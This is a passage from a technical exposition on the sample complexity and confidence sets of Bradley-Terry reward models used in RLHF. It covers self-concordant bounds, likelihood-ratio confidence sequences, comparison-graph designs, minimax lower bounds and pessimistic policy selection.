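| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 400 | 200 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.105 | 950 | 114 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 | 15,000 | 101 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 2.2 million | 100 |

When the reward difference between two responses is large, the variance of its estimate is close to one divided by the number of upsets, which are labels in which the lower-reward response is preferred. A standard error of 0.1 therefore requires about 100 upsets. At a difference of 10, an upset occurs about once in 22,000 labels, so 100 upsets require about 2.2 million labels. Each further unit of difference makes upsets about e times rarer.

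With fewer labels, there may be no upsets. A thousand labels on a pair whose rewards differ by 10 are unanimous 96% of the time. Unanimity among a thousand labels shows, with 95% confidence, that the difference is at least 5.8, but it sets no upper limit. The lower limit rises only with the logarithm of the number of labels, so ten times as many unanimous labels would raise it by 2.3.

Estimates of large differences are also sensitive to labeling errors. Suppose an annotator presses the wrong button once in 10,000 labels. Over 2.2 million labels on the last pair in the table, these errors add about 220 upsets to the 100 that the Bradley-Terry model predicts, and the estimated difference drops from 10 to about 8.8.

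### How much of 1/γ² is real

For a single pair whose reward difference is at the edge of the allowed range, the variance of the estimate from n labels is about 1/(γn). The argument behind Zhu and colleagues' lemma, even in its sharper form for an exact minimiser, bounds the mean squared error only by 1/(4γ²n). For a mean squared error of 0.01 at a reward difference of 5, that bound requires about 570,000 labels, when about 15,000 are enough. At a difference of 10, it requires about 12 billion instead of 2.2 million.

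The slack arises because the proof bounds the noise and the curvature separately. It bounds the variance of a label from above by 1/4, its value for two equally good responses, and the curvature of the loss from below by γ, its value for the most unequal pair allowed. But both quantities equal σ'(z), so no pair can have the largest noise and the smallest curvature at once. Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, identify the same problem in earlier work on logistic bandits. In a logistic bandit, an algorithm repeatedly picks an option with known features x and observes a yes-or-no outcome, where the probability of a yes is σ(θᵀx). The likelihood is the same as for pairwise labels, except that the option's features replace the feature difference.

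With several features, the large-sample covariance of θ̂ is H⁻¹/n, as in the Wald interval. Since H is at least γΣ, the mean of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ is asymptotically at most d/(γn). So the asymptotic error contains at most one factor of 1/γ, and the second factor comes from the proof.

Even the first factor appears only if, for some direction, every pair that provides information about it lies in the flat part of the logistic curve. Suppose two responses differ by one unit of a feature whose weight is 10. If they differed by only a quarter of a unit, the reward difference would be 2.5, and one label would provide about 96 times as much information about the weight. If one label in ten came from such pairs, the total needed for a standard error of 0.1 would fall from 2.2 million to about 210,000. An algorithm that chooses its own pairs can include pairs like these to avoid exponential label counts.

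### Self-concordance and the local Hessian

To replace γ with the actual slopes, a proof has to cope with not knowing θ*. It can evaluate the Hessian at the estimate or at a candidate θ, but it then needs to know how quickly the Hessian changes between one θ and another. For the logistic link, σ'' = σ'(1 − 2σ), and therefore

|σ''(z)| ≤ σ'(z).

This property is a form of self-concordance. It means that the logarithm of the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of reward, so the slopes at z₁ and z₂ differ by at most a factor of e^|z₁ − z₂|. A more useful consequence concerns the average slope between the two points. If D = |z₁ − z₂|, the average is at least

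σ'(z₁) · (1 − e^(−D))/D ≥ σ'(z₁)/(1 + D).

*Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives a short proof. If two points are 4 apart, the slope at the second may be only 1/55 of the slope at the first, but the average slope between them is still at least a fifth of the slope at the first. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) lists a matrix version, in which the penalty depends on how far two reward functions disagree on the labelled pairs. Larger disagreements on other pairs don't add to the penalty.

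Faury and colleagues combine self-concordance with a better measure of noise. Define the unaveraged Hessian

H_n(θ) = Σ_i σ'(θᵀx_i) x_i x_iᵀ,

and let s = Σ_i (y_i − σ(θ*ᵀx_i)) x_i be the gradient of the log-likelihood at the truth. With the pairs fixed, s has mean zero and covariance H_n(θ*). If this matrix is invertible, sᵀH_n(θ*)⁻¹s therefore has mean exactly d, whatever the value of γ. Pairs with near-certain labels contribute little curvature, but they contribute equally little noise.

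The mean of this quantity is not enough to build a confidence set, so Faury and colleagues prove a tail inequality for it. This Bernstein-type inequality uses the variance of each label as well as its range. They add λI to the Hessian, and with λ = d log T, the norm of s stays of order √(d log T) throughout T rounds with high probability. This bound has no factor of 1/γ.

The last step converts the gradient into an error in θ. The gradients of the log-likelihood at θ̂ and θ* differ by the average Hessian between them times θ̂ − θ*. Suppose that the feature vectors have length at most 1, and that θ̂ and θ* have length at most S. Their reward differences on any labelled pair then disagree by at most 2S, and self-concordance bounds the average Hessian below by H_n(θ)/(1 + 2S) at either endpoint. This gives the set

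‖θ − θ̂‖_{H_n(θ)+λI} ≤ (1 + 2S) · ρ_n,

where ρ_n is the bound on the gradient, including a term for the regularisation. The set is not an ellipsoid, because the matrix depends on the candidate θ. It extends further towards candidates that predict near-unanimous labels, since the data constrain them less.

In the worst case, switching from this norm to the one based on Σ multiplies the error by 1/√γ, compared with 1/γ for older sets. Filippi and colleagues conjectured this improvement in 2010 from an asymptotic argument, and Faury and colleagues proved it for finite samples. Their bound on predicted probabilities also includes a factor of √(4 + 8S), which grows slowly with S. For S = 10 and a range of 10, the product of 1/√γ and √(4 + 8S) is about 1,400, compared with 22,000 for 1/γ. In their most refined bound, the leading term contains only the local slope and shrinks like 1/√n when the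 data cover every direction. The term with 1/γ shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithms.

Faury and colleagues also argue that the flat region should do little harm in a logistic bandit, because the bandit's payoff is the probability itself, which hardly changes there. This argument applies only partly to RLHF, because the penalised objective and suboptimality both depend on the reward differences, not just on the preference probabilities.

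### Confidence sequences

The set in Zhu and colleagues' lemma contains θ* with probability 1 − δ when the sample size is fixed in advance and the pairs are chosen without regard to the labels. RLHF projects often violate both conditions. Developers may check the reward model after each batch and stop when it looks good enough, and they may use a model trained on earlier labels to generate the next batch of responses.

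Checking the confidence set repeatedly makes it more likely to miss the true value at least once. If an analyst computes a 95% interval for a mean at five equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses the mean is about 14%. Choosing pairs based on earlier labels causes a different problem. For example, a rule might label a pair once and repeat it only if the first response wins. Given that the pair appears twice, the first response won the first comparison with probability 1 rather than σ(z). This violates the lemma's requirement that the labels be independent Bradley-Terry draws given the pairs.

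A confidence sequence solves both problems. It is a series of sets C₁, C₂, …, one after each label, such that

P(θ* ∈ C_t for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

Because the guarantee covers all t at once, it also covers whatever t the analyst stops at, for whatever reason. This is time-uniform validity.

The usual construction compares likelihoods. Let ℓ_t(θ) be the log-likelihood of the first t labels, and for a fixed θ define the likelihood ratio

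M_t(θ) = exp(ℓ_t(θ) − ℓ_t(θ*)).

A new label on a pair with feature difference x multiplies this ratio by σ(θᵀx)/σ(θ*ᵀx) if the first response wins and by σ(−θᵀx)/σ(−θ*ᵀx) if it loses. These outcomes have probabilities σ(θ*ᵀx) and σ(−θ*ᵀx), so the expected multiplier is

σ(θᵀx) + σ(−θᵀx) = 1.

The denominators cancel for every x, so the algorithm can choose the pair in any way, as long as it chooses before seeing the label. The ratio is therefore a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. It starts at 1 and is never negative, so by Ville's inequality (1939) the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. This means a wrong θ fixed in advance is unlikely ever to fit the labels much better than the true one.

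### The likelihood-ratio set

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to M_t(θ̂_t), because the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂_t depends on the labels. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (Lee, Yun and Jun, 2024) avoids this problem by taking the uniform average of M_t(θ) over Θ, a convex set of weight vectors that contains θ* and has no vector longer than S. This average is also a martingale that starts at 1, so by Ville's inequality it stays below 1/δ at every t with probability at least 1 − δ.

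It remains to show that the average cannot be small if θ̂_t fits much better than θ*. Shrink Θ by a factor c towards θ̂_t. The shrunken copy has a fraction c^d of the volume, and none of its points is further than 2Sc from θ̂_t. If the log-likelihood changes by at most L_t per unit of distance, every point in the copy has a log-likelihood within 2ScL_t of the maximum. The copy alone then contributes at least

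c^d · exp(ℓ_t(θ̂_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) − 2ScL_t)

to the average. Since the whole average is below 1/δ, taking logarithms gives

ℓ_t(θ̂_t) − ℓ_t(θ*) ≤ log(1/δ) + d log(1/c) + 2ScL_t.

Lee and colleagues reach the same inequality through a formula for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Choosing c = min(1, d/(2SL_t)) makes the right-hand side at most

β_t = log(1/δ) + d · log(max(e, 2eSL_t/d)).

The confidence set contains every θ in Θ whose log-likelihood is within β_t of the maximum. The symbols are:

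- δ, the permitted probability that the sequence ever misses θ*
- d, the dimension of Θ
- S, the assumed bound on the length of the weights, written B in the previous section
- L_t, the length of the longest gradient of ℓ_t anywhere in Θ.

Each label contributes (y − σ(θᵀx))x to the gradient, so L_t is at most t times the length of the longest feature difference. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the construction to pairwise comparisons in *Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, and note that two feature vectors of length 1 can have a difference of length 2. This doubles the comparisons' part of L_t, which adds at most 0.69d to the radius.

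The radius does not contain γ, and S appears only inside the logarithm. In the best earlier radius for logistic models, S multiplied log(1/δ). The new set is also convex, so convex optimisation can find the largest and smallest reward difference it allows.

The real loss of information remains, because the log-likelihood itself is nearly flat where labels are almost unanimous. For one pair with 100 unanimous labels, S = 10 and δ = 0.05, the radius is 11.6 and the confidence set contains every reward difference from 2.1 to the assumed maximum of 10. An exact binomial bound for this pair at this sample size alone would start at 3.5, so the set is also wider because it must be valid at all sample sizes simultaneously and because the argument behind it is looser.

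For calculations with many features an ellipsoid is more convenient. By self-concordance, Lee and colleagues' set lies inside the ellipsoid

‖θ − θ̂_t‖²_{H_t(θ̂_t)+λI} ≤ 2(1 + S)(β_t + 4S²λ).

The drawback of this step is a factor that grows linearly with S. The table applies both sets to the previous section's example of 1,000 labels and two features, with λ = 0. For each set, it compares the half-width of the 95% interval for the first weight, whose estimate is 1, with the bound based on γ for an exact minimiser.

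| Largest reward difference allowed | Slope floor γ | Bound based on γ | Ellipsoid | Likelihood-ratio set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 180 | 1.5 | 0.51 |

The rows use the same labels and differ only in the analyst's assumption, which barely affects the likelihood-ratio set. Unlike the bound based on γ, this set also remains valid under continuous monitoring and adaptive choice. The simultaneous Wald interval has a half-width of 0.18 in every row, but its guarantee is only asymptotic and requires a fixed sample size.

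Lee and colleagues also compared confidence sets in simulated logistic bandits with two features, 10,000 rounds and S between 4 and 10. After the final round, their likelihood-ratio set and a weighted version by Emmenegger and colleagues were tighter than two earlier sets designed for logistic models. In a second run with 10 options per round instead of 20, their set was again tighter than Emmenegger and colleagues' when the options changed every round, but the algorithm based on it lost more reward. The ellipsoid did worse than the exact set in most settings and gave erratic results with a fixed list of options and large S. These experiments support the claim about tightness for two features but give little indication of how the sets compare when d is in the thousands and the term d log t dominates.

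### Sharper sets from 2025 and 2026

Clerico, Flynn and colleagues (2025) explain the radius more generally in *Confidence Sequences for Generalized Linear Models via Regret Analysis*. Their argument uses a rule that assigns a probability to each label before seeing it. The ratio of the rule's probability for the whole sequence to the probability under θ* is a martingale, by the same cancellation as before. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's log-likelihood never exceeds that of θ* by log(1/δ) or more. If the rule's log-likelihood is also provably within some amount of the maximum, then the log-likelihood of θ* is within that amount plus log(1/δ) of the maximum. The proof only needs such a rule to exist, so the rule never has to be run.

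Lee and colleagues' average over Θ corresponds to a rule that starts from a uniform prior. Clerico and colleagues use a Gaussian prior with standard deviation s in each coordinate. For the logistic link and n labels their radius is

‖θ̂‖²/(2s²) + ½ log det(I + s²nΣ/4) + log(1/δ),

where θ̂ now maximises the log-likelihood minus ‖θ‖²/(2s²). The analyst fixes s in advance but needs no bound on θ*. The determinant depends on the pairs that annotators actually labelled, so directions without data cost nothing.

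In the two-feature example with s = 2, this radius is 9.0, while Lee and colleagues' is 20.2 when S = 2. The half-width for the first weight falls from 0.48 to 0.32, whatever reward range the analyst allows. Much of the gain comes from how the proofs treat parameters near θ̂. Lee and colleagues allow for the log-likelihood falling linearly with distance from θ̂, so they average over a region whose size shrinks like 1/n. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood falls only quadratically, so the proof can use a larger region, of size 1/√n, which halves the coefficient of d log n.

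If the choice of pairs does not depend on the labels and n is fixed, Clerico and colleagues can remove the dependence on n altogether. For the logistic link the radius becomes

d · log(1 + 1/(2γ)) + 2 log(1/δ).

This radius grows about linearly with the reward range, because log(1/γ) is roughly equal to the range, whereas 1/γ grows exponentially. The fixed-design radius is smaller than the radius that allows adaptive choice only when n is large enough for log n to outweigh log(1/γ). In the two-feature example, the fixed-design radius is 9.5 for a range of 2 and 20.6 for a range of 8, compared with 9.0 for the adaptive version.

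Each update to the confidence sets above requires the whole history of labels. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (2025) instead constructs a tight confidence set from an estimator that processes each observation once, so the time and memory needed per round do not grow. *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback* (2026) uses Lee and colleagues' radius for a mixture of ratings and comparisons, with log(2/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

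Zeng and colleagues also study such mixtures, and suggest that one kind of feedback can help where the other is saturated. Ratings could help in this way when reward differences are large. If annotators could rate responses on the reward's own scale, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, then 200 ratings of each response would estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1, whether the true difference was 0 or 10. Comparisons alone would need 2.2 million labels to reach the same standard error at a difference of 10. But real rating scales have a top and a bottom, so ratings near either end lose information in much the same way as comparisons do.

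## How many labels does a given accuracy need, and could any method use fewer?

The earlier bounds give the error for a given number of labels. Anyone planning to collect data needs the reverse. Take the bound for an exact minimiser with λ = 0, set its radius equal to a target error ε, and solve for n. With t = log(1/δ), the error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ (d + 2√(dt) + 2t) / (4γ²ε²).

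Because 2√(dt) is never more than d + t, this number is of order (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²ε²).

### What each factor costs

Suppose the reward has nine unknown weights and reward differences are at most 2 in absolute value, so γ = 0.105. The formula then gives about 14,400 labels for an error of at most 0.2 with 95% probability. The table shows how this number changes when one requirement is changed at a time.

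| Change | Labels |
|---|---|
| None | 14,400 |
| Error of 0.1 instead of 0.2 | 57,500 |
| Probability of 99.9% instead of 95% | 21,900 |
| 90 weights instead of 9 | 73,000 |
| Reward range of 4 instead of 2 | 508,000 |

Halving the error takes four times as many labels, as in most statistical problems. Raising the probability that the guarantee holds takes few extra labels, because δ enters only through its logarithm. The number of labels also grows with the number of weights, in proportion to d when d is large, because each independent direction of θ contributes its own error. The reward range increases the number of labels far more than any other factor, although one of the two powers of 1/γ comes from the proof, as the previous section explained.

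The Σ norm averages squared errors over the labelled pairs, so a small value doesn't guarantee a small error on every pair. If a pair accounts for a fraction w of the labels, its error can be as large as ε/√w. With ε = 0.2, a pair that received 1% of the labels could be wrong by 2, the whole range allowed in the example. Accuracy on unlabelled pairs depends on how the labelled pairs connect to them, which is easiest to see with a fixed list of items.

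### Comparison graphs

Let there be d items, each with its own reward, so that the feature vector of an item is 1 in that item's position and 0 elsewhere. Draw a graph with a node for each item and an edge between two items whenever annotators compared them. The design covariance Σ is then the graph's Laplacian matrix L. For any vector u,

uᵀLu = Σ w_jk (u_j − u_k)²,

where the sum runs over the edges and w_jk is the share of labels that went to items j and k.

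If the graph is disconnected, the labels cannot identify some reward differences. When annotators never compare an item from group A with one from group B, we cannot tell from the labels whether a constant has been added to every reward in A. The same is true of a constant added to every reward for a single prompt.

Shah and colleagues use this case to criticise earlier lower bounds that depend only on how many neighbours each item has. Every item in a disconnected graph can have many neighbours, so those bounds don't reflect that estimation is impossible.

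### Ten items

Connected graphs also differ in how many labels they need for a given accuracy. One example has ten items with nearly equal rewards and n labels spread evenly over the edges. When n is large, n labels on one pair estimate its reward difference with variance v/n, where v is the single-label variance. For the logistic link and equal rewards, v = 1/0.25 = 4.

In a chain, annotators compare item 1 with item 2, item 2 with item 3, and so on. Each of the nine pairs gets n/9 labels, so each estimated difference between neighbours has variance 9v/n. The estimated difference between the two end items is the sum of these nine independent estimates, so its variance is 81v/n.

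If annotators compare every pair, there are 45 edges with n/45 labels each. The direct comparison of two items has variance 45v/n, five times that of a link in the chain. But each of the other eight items provides an indirect route of two edges, with variance 90v/n. Independent estimates combine by adding the reciprocals of their variances:

n/(45v) + 8 · n/(90v) = n/(9v).

The variance is therefore 9v/n. By symmetry, the 28 edges among the other eight items do not affect it. With 900 labels, the standard error for any two items is 0.2 when annotators compare all pairs. For the two ends of the chain it is 0.6, and the chain would need 8,100 labels to reduce that to 0.2.

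The same arithmetic works for any graph because variances combine like electrical resistances. They add along a path and decrease when there are parallel paths. The table gives variances in units of v/n.

| Graph | Edges | Average over labelled pairs | Average over all 45 pairs | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 9 | 9 | 33 | 81 |
| Two groups of five, joined by one edge | 21 | 9 | 22.9 | 37.8 |
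| Ring | 10 | 9 | 18.3 | 25 |
| Star (one item against each of the others) | 9 | 9 | 16.2 | 18 |
| Every pair | 45 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The average over labelled pairs is 9 in every row. For any connected graph on d items it is d − 1, the number of independent differences among the items. This is why the formula for the Σ norm does not depend on the graph. A chain does as well as any other design on the pairs that annotators saw, and is weaker only on the others.

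The example also shows that the formula is conservative. With 900 labels, the root-mean-square error over labelled pairs is about 0.2, whereas the formula gives 14,400 labels for nine unknown weights, which is 16 times as many. This gap is the product of two factors: about 2.8 from using a tail inequality to guarantee the error with 95% probability, and about 5.7 from allowing for reward differences of up to 2 when the true ones are near zero.

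Comparing every pair is best here because the rewards are nearly equal. If neighbours on the chain instead differed by 2, so that the ends differed by 18, the variance of the estimated end-to-end difference would be about 770/n for the chain and 2,180/n for all pairs. The chain would do better because most of the 45 pairs would be so unequal that their labels would be almost certain and add little information. But to choose this chain, the analyst would have to know the order of the items before collecting the labels.

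### Bounds for larger graphs

Shah and colleagues prove bounds on the sum of squared errors over all items, for any graph and any strongly log-concave link. Holding the link and the reward range fixed, the maximum likelihood estimate has an expected error of at most order

d/(λ₂n),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L. It is zero for a disconnected graph and small for a graph with a bottleneck. Each label adds 2/n to the trace of L, so the d − 1 non-zero eigenvalues add up to 2 and λ₂ cannot exceed 2/(d − 1). The upper bound is therefore never better than order d²/n, and a lower bound of the same order holds for every graph. The square arises because each item appears in about 2n/d of the labels, which gives a squared error of order d/n per item, and there are d items.

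Comparing all pairs achieves d²/n, and so does a star. For a chain, a ring or two dense groups joined by one edge, the error lies between order d³/n and order d⁴/n. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the exact rate is tr(L†)/n, where L† is the pseudo-inverse of L and tr(L†) is the sum of the reciprocals of L's non-zero eigenvalues. They prove this rate for the easier case where annotators report a numerical difference with Gaussian noise. For the logistic link, large-sample theory supports the conjecture, because the Hessian lies between γL and L/4 and the error therefore lies between 4tr(L†)/n and tr(L†)/(γn). On a chain, tr(L†) grows like d³, which matches the lower of the two proven bounds.

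*Minimax Rate for Learning From Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* (Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama, 2020) studies the same problem for the Bradley-Terry model only, with k labels on every edge of a fixed graph. It measures error in e^r, the exponential of the reward, so its rates are not directly comparable with those above.

Comparing all d(d − 1)/2 pairs reaches the best rate, but Shah and colleagues show that expanders, which are sparse graphs without bottlenecks, reach it too. With 1,000 items there are 499,500 pairs, but a graph in which each item has six partners has only 3,000. Shah and colleagues recommend the sparse graph when labels are few.

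In simulations with the probit link, Shah and colleagues found that the error scaled as d²/n for all pairs and for the star, and was largest for the chain and the two joined groups. They also ran three experiments on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between cities. Each experiment had 140 workers, each randomly assigned to one of five graphs. Comparing all pairs generally gave the smallest error and the chain the largest. They warn that a wrong link could change such results on real data.

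### Why no method can do much better

Maximum likelihood is one way of turning labels into rewards, and a cleverer one might conceivably need far fewer labels. Shah and colleagues rule this out with a lower bound on the error of every possible estimator, for pairs chosen before any labels arrive. The argument reduces estimation to a guessing game:

1. Build a large set of candidate reward vectors. There are about e^(0.3d) strings of d zeros and ones such that any two differ in at least 1% of their positions. A linear map based on L turns each string into a reward vector, so that the squared distance between two candidates in the Σ norm is between 0.01s² and s². The number s is free for now.
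2. Check that the candidates produce similar labels. For the logistic link, if two candidates disagree by a about the reward difference of a pair, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their distributions for one label is at most a²/8. Over all n labels it is at most ns²/8.
3. Suppose an estimator were accurate to within half the smallest distance between candidates. Picking the candidate nearest to its estimate would then always reveal which one generated the labels.
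4. Apply Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. If someone draws one of M candidates at random, any guess based on the labels is wrong with probability at least 1 − (K + log 2)/log M, where K is the average divergence between candidates.

Setting s² = 0.8d/n makes K at most 0.1d. Since log M is about 0.3d, every method guesses wrong more than half the time when there are 20 or more items. Each wrong guess means a squared error of at least 0.01s²/4, so for at least one candidate, the expected squared error in the Σ norm is at least about 0.001 · d/n.

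The upper bound for maximum likelihood is also proportional to d/n, so no method can improve on it by more than a factor that stays fixed as d and n grow. But the lower bound's constant, 0.001, is too small to be useful for planning. When rewards are nearly equal, maximum likelihood has an error of about 4(d − 1)/n, thousands of times larger than the lower bound. For large n, Fisher information gives a lower bound that matches this error to leading order. No estimator can have a worst-case error below 4(d − 1)/n, to that order, over a small neighbourhood of equal rewards.

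The lower bound also requires n to exceed a multiple of tr(L†)/B², where B is now the largest absolute reward allowed. With fewer labels, the candidates would have to fall outside this range, and the range assumption limits the error more than the labels do. For general linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues say that a similar argument shows their confidence bound is optimal, and they prove a separate lower bound on policy suboptimality.

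### The gap in γ

The agreement between the bounds doesn't extend to the reward range. Shah and colleagues state the dependence through γ and a second quantity, ζ, which is the largest slope of the link divided by F(2B)(1 − F(2B)). Their bounds on the expected squared error in the Σ norm are of order

d/(ζn) from below and ζ²d/(γ²n) from above.

The upper bound contains ζ²/γ² in the 2016 journal version but ζ/γ in the 2015 preprint. For the logistic link, ζ = 1/(4γ), so the lower bound shrinks in proportion to γ while the journal version's upper bound grows like 1/γ⁴. With B = 1, the definitions give γ = 0.105 and ζ = 2.38, although the paper prints 0.25 and 1.43. Using the values from the definitions, d/n is multiplied by 0.42 in the lower bound and 514 in the upper bound, before the unknown constants. The gap between the bounds grows exponentially with B.

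Both bounds can be tightened for the logistic link. A lower bound that falls as the range grows cannot be sharp, because allowing more reward functions never makes the worst case easier. The factor of 1/ζ in the lower bound comes from a general bound on the divergence, and using the logistic bound of a²/8 from step 2 removes it. In the upper bound, ζ limits the size of each label's contribution to the gradient, which is at most 1 for the logistic link, so 1 can replace ζ. The lower bound is then d/n and the upper bound is d/(γ²n).

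For large n, the remaining gap depends on the graph. Suppose the ten items on a chain alternate between two rewards that are 2B apart. Every labelled pair then lies where the slope equals γ, so the mean squared error over labelled pairs is 9/(γn). One factor of 1/γ is therefore unavoidable on a chain. If annotators compare all pairs of the same ten items, each item is also compared with four others that have the same reward. Only the difference between the two groups is hard to estimate, so the factor of 1/γ applies to only one of the nine directions.

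Any guarantee on expected error requires some limit on the range of the rewards. Whatever the rewards are, the better item wins all n comparisons with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. When this happens, an estimator cannot tell the true rewards from the same rewards multiplied by a thousand. Shah and colleagues use this to prove that every estimator has infinite worst-case expected error if rewards are unbounded.

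### Numerical ratings

Annotators could instead rate each item on a numerical scale. Shah and colleagues show that the error depends on n and d in the same way for ratings as for comparisons, even though a rating seems to contain much more information than the one bit from a comparison. If n ratings are spread evenly over d items, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ_c, each item's squared error is σ_c²d/n and the sum is σ_c²d²/n. (Their proposition gives d/n for both methods, but their theorem implies d²/n for comparisons.) The better choice therefore depends on the noise and the reward range, not on the number of labels or items.

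With nearly equal rewards, the logistic link and many items, the variance of an estimated reward difference is 2σ_c²d/n from ratings and about 4d/n from comparisons of all pairs. Ratings therefore need fewer judgements if σ_c is below 1.41, on the scale where a reward difference of 1 means the better item is preferred 73% of the time. Under the noisy-judge model behind the logistic link, the error in each perceived quality has a standard deviation of 1.28. If ratings were that noisy, they would need only 18% fewer judgements than comparisons. Reducing a judgement to one bit requires few extra judgements here because each comparison involves two items. The number of extra judgements rises steeply with larger reward differences, as the previous section found.

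People may also be noisier when they rate items than when they compare them. Shah and colleagues tested this with seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, each with 100 workers assigned at random to rate or to compare. To make the two kinds of response comparable, they converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score.

| Task | Errors, direct comparison | Errors, converted ratings | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
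|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Sound frequencies | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Product taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Search relevance | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster in every task and more accurate in six of the seven. The last two tasks have no correct answer, so their figures measure disagreement among workers. These two tasks are the closest to judging a language model's responses, and each method has a small advantage in one of them.

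For three of the tasks, Shah and colleagues also fitted scores to the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave a clearly lower mean squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330), a somewhat lower one for sounds (0.444 against 0.508), and about the same for spelling (0.358 against 0.350). In all three tasks, the scores fitted to comparisons ranked the items more accurately. Comparing also took 27 to 56% less time across the seven tasks, so giving both methods equal annotator time would favour comparisons further.

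## Why can a well-fitted reward model give a bad policy, and what does pessimism guarantee?

The bounds so far measure error over the labelled pairs, but a policy may choose responses that those pairs give little information about. Zhu and colleagues' four-response problem from the first section shows how this can ruin the greedy policy.

### One unlucky label

The problem has one prompt and three features, with true weights θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n labeled comparisons, n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂, and one is between a₂ and a₃. a₄ is never compared, but it shares its features with the others, so the labels still determine its fitted reward. The table gives the true rewards and the fitted rewards for large n.

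| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a₃ wins its comparison | Fitted reward if a₂ wins it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | −1.36 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | −1.46 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The responses a₁ and a₂ differ only in the second feature, so the n − 1 labels comparing them determine only the second weight. The single label comparing a₂ and a₃ provides all the information about the first weight. Since a₂ is worse than a₃ by 1, the annotator prefers a₂ with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27. If the annotator does prefer a₂, the likelihood keeps rising as the first weight grows, so the estimate lies at the edge of the allowed set (weights that sum to zero and have length at most B = 2).

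The greedy policy then picks a₁, whose true reward is 1.0 below that of a₄. More labels do not help, because they all concern a₁ and a₂. For large n the expected suboptimality is therefore about 0.27. Zhu and colleagues' lower bound of 0.1 comes from rougher estimates of the same probabilities.

The confidence set remains valid throughout. After the unlucky label, the first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n labels depends on it, so it adds 2.36/√n to the error in the Σ norm, which is 0.11 for 500 labels and 0.01 for 50,000. In this norm, which the earlier sections used to measure error, the reward model keeps improving as n grows, and its predictions on fresh pairs drawn in the same proportions would look excellent.

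The example relies on the informative comparison becoming rarer as the dataset grows. If 1% of 5,000 labels compared a₂ with a₃, the chance that those 50 labels favoured a₂ overall would be below 0.3%, and the greedy policy would almost always do well. For a language model, the worry is that even a very large dataset may contain hardly any examples of some kinds of response that the policy can produce.

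### Choosing a policy by its lower bound

Pessimism is the remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, borrowing it from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm has to learn from a fixed dataset. Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, works as follows:

1. Compute the maximum likelihood estimate θ̂ and the radius β of the confidence set in the norm of A = Σ + λI.
2. For each policy π, average the features of its responses over the distribution of prompts, and subtract a fixed reference vector v. Call the result c(π).
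3. Give the policy the lowest value that the confidence ellipsoid allows, Ĵ(π) = c(π)ᵀθ̂ − β√(c(π)ᵀA⁻¹c(π)).
4. Return the policy π̂ with the highest Ĵ.

The reference vector v is a baseline, so Ĵ is a lower bound on how much better the policy is than a response with features v.

The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove. Let J'(π) = c(π)ᵀθ* be the true value of a policy relative to the baseline, and let π* be the best policy. The baseline cancels from differences, so the suboptimality of π̂ is

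[J'(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J'(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises Ĵ. The last one is at most zero whenever the confidence set contains θ*, since Ĵ is then a lower bound on the true value of every policy. Only the first bracket remains. The interval for c(π*)ᵀθ* has half-width β√(c(π*)ᵀA⁻¹c(π*)), and Ĵ(π*) is its lower end, so the truth can exceed Ĵ(π*) by at most the full width. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore,

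suboptimality ≤ 2β · √(c(π*)ᵀA⁻¹c(π*)).

This is Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.2, with the 2 absorbed into their constant C.

For a greedy policy, Ĵ is the fitted value, so the last bracket in the same decomposition is the amount by which the reward model overestimates the chosen policy's value. Nothing forces this error to be small, and searching for a high fitted reward tends to make it large. The pessimistic rule needs an accurate value only for the best policy, because underestimates are enough for the others.

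In the example, take v = 0, and drop the third feature, which is zero for every response. The first two weights can then be at most 1.63 in absolute value, which gives a slope floor of 0.137 and, for 95% confidence, a radius of about 26/√n. The penalties are as follows:

- for a₁ and a₂, at least 26, because one label in n informs the first weight
- for a₃, zero, because its features equal the baseline
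- for a₄, 26/√(n − 1).

No fitted reward can exceed 1.63, so the pessimistic policy never picks a₁ or a₂, whatever the value of the single label. It picks a₃, losing 0.1 in reward, until there are enough labels to establish that a₄ is better. With this radius, that takes about 69,000 labels.

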